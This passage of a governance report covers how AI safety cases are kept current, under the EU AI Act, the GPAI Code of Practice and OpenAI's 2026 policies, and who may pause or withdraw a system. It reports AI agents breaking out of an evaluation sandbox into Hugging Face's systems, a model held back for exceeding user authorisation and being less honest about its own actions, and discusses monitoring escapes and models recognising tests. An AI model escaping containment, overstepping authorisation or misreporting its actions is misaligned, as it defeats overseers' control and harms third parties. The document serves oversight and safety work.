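Developers can plan for a substantial modification more than for any other trigger, because changes planned in the initial conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In that assessment, the developer could describe how it will update its filter against new tricks and which tests each update must pass. Sales staff also need to know about this trigger, because their advertisements may change the system's intended purpose.

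### Serious-incident reports

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

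Suppose the last filter misses a recommendation to reject every applicant over 50, and an employer follows it. Once Article 73 applies to the assistant, the developer probably has to report this. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the assistant in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer's instinct would be to patch the filter that evening, so the incident plan should require her to save the affected version and make sure someone has notified the authorities before she patches it.

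This comes close to a duty to reopen the case, because a developer could hardly assess the risk honestly while ignoring the filter's failure. But Article 73 does not mention assurance cases, and a developer could file the report and leave the old argument unchanged. The article also applies too late to be the only trigger. It would not have covered any of the 40 discriminatory recommendations that the filter blocked in the earlier example. The developer should set its own trigger much lower, perhaps at the third blocked recommendation of the same kind.

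### The EU Code of Practice

The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest thing in EU law to a general duty to revisit a justification. The code is voluntary. Providers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security part applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it would concern the supplier of the job-application assistant's model, not the assistant's developer.

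A provider that signs this part submits a "Model Report" to the AI Office. In it, the provider has to justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In assurance-case terms, the provider has to list some of its defeaters in advance.

The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and developments that make the earlier evaluations less valid. A newly published attack could be one such development. If the provider causes the change, for instance by giving the model new tools, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it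 must finish the update within a "reasonable" time. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code therefore requires signatories to revisit a justification once something has undermined it. Assurance 2.0 is stricter, because a bare doubt is enough to block a claim, whereas a provider under the Code can wait for reasonable grounds and a material effect. The justification concerns risk, not lawfulness, so a court ruling that left the risk unchanged would not obviously require an update. The duty to update a report also does not require signatories to suspend the model in the meantime.

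Including near misses is helpful because Article 73 omits them. An update to the supplier's report would be a useful trigger for the job-application developer to review a defeater. But the report goes to the AI Office, so the developer would have to ask for notice of updates in its contract.

### OpenAI's statements in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since published two statements relevant to how an AI company might keep a safety case current.

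OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

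The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that contain several triggers. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company.

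OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the account to those later stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release. OpenAI writes that the Hugging Face incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". (A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.) OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings.

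In an assurance case, the incident would be a rebutting defeater of the claim that the sandbox contains the model. OpenAI's response is to combine several layers of protection rather than rely on that claim alone. If a sandbox failed once in 100 attempts and a monitor missed one escape in 20, only one attempt in 2,000 would succeed unnoticed. But the monitor's miss rate has to be measured on real or simulated escapes, because a model that finds an unusual way out of the sandbox may also be doing something the monitor was not built to recognise. A case that simply multiplied the two layers' general failure rates would be open to that objection.

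The two statements set out what a safety case should cover and which safeguards OpenAI uses, but neither appears to contain a full case with its defeaters listed. An outsider therefore can't check which doubts the company considered or why it dismissed them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is unsure that the September guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now.

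### Who may reopen, suspend or withdraw a case

Reopening a case should be easy. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a disclosure framework under which any OpenAI employee can flag misaligned behaviour for investigation, although technical staff decide whether to publish it. Lawyers also need to be able to reopen a case. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and Californian law, OpenAI promises updates when regulatory requirements change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the general counsel is among those who can propose these updates.

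Suspension needs a default rule, because people under pressure will otherwise keep the system running while they investigate. OpenAI adopted one in August. When monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Assurance 2.0 does.

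OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so the combined delay could still let the activity continue for about an hour. The November measures are faster for research. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

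Restarting an AI system should be harder than stopping it. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent, and should start or resume training or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

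*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that executives, who may have little technical background, make the final decision about deployment. They can also decide not to release a system. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised.

People other than executives also have this power. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An employer with reason to think that the assistant presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority, and does not need the provider's agreement to do so.

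The job-application developer should decide in advance what happens to the assistant when someone raises a doubt. Stopping it for every new doubt would be safe in one sense, but colleagues would soon hesitate to raise any. The following rules, also a proposal, depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a wrong ranking can do.

| Situation | The assistant meanwhile | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
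| Someone raises a doubt without evidence | Runs as before; an investigator has 14 days | The person responsible for C0 |
| Three to six changed rankings in a monthly sample | Runs, but employers may not reject anyone unread | The engineer on call |
| C1 is false, or seven or more rankings change | No ranking for employers who reject applicants unread; a warning for the rest | The product director |
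| New guidance leaves C2 unsupported | Runs while the lawyers investigate, with a deadline | The head of legal |
| The lawyers conclude that the assistant breaches a duty in force | Withdrawn from that country until repaired | The chief executive |

The deadlines matter because readers can't tell from an unsupported claim how long it has lacked support. If nobody answers the doubt within the 14 days, it should go to the product director, who must extend the deadline in writing or restrict the assistant. The product director also has a commercial reason to lift a suspension early, so lifting one should require a second signature from someone whose bonus does not depend on sales.
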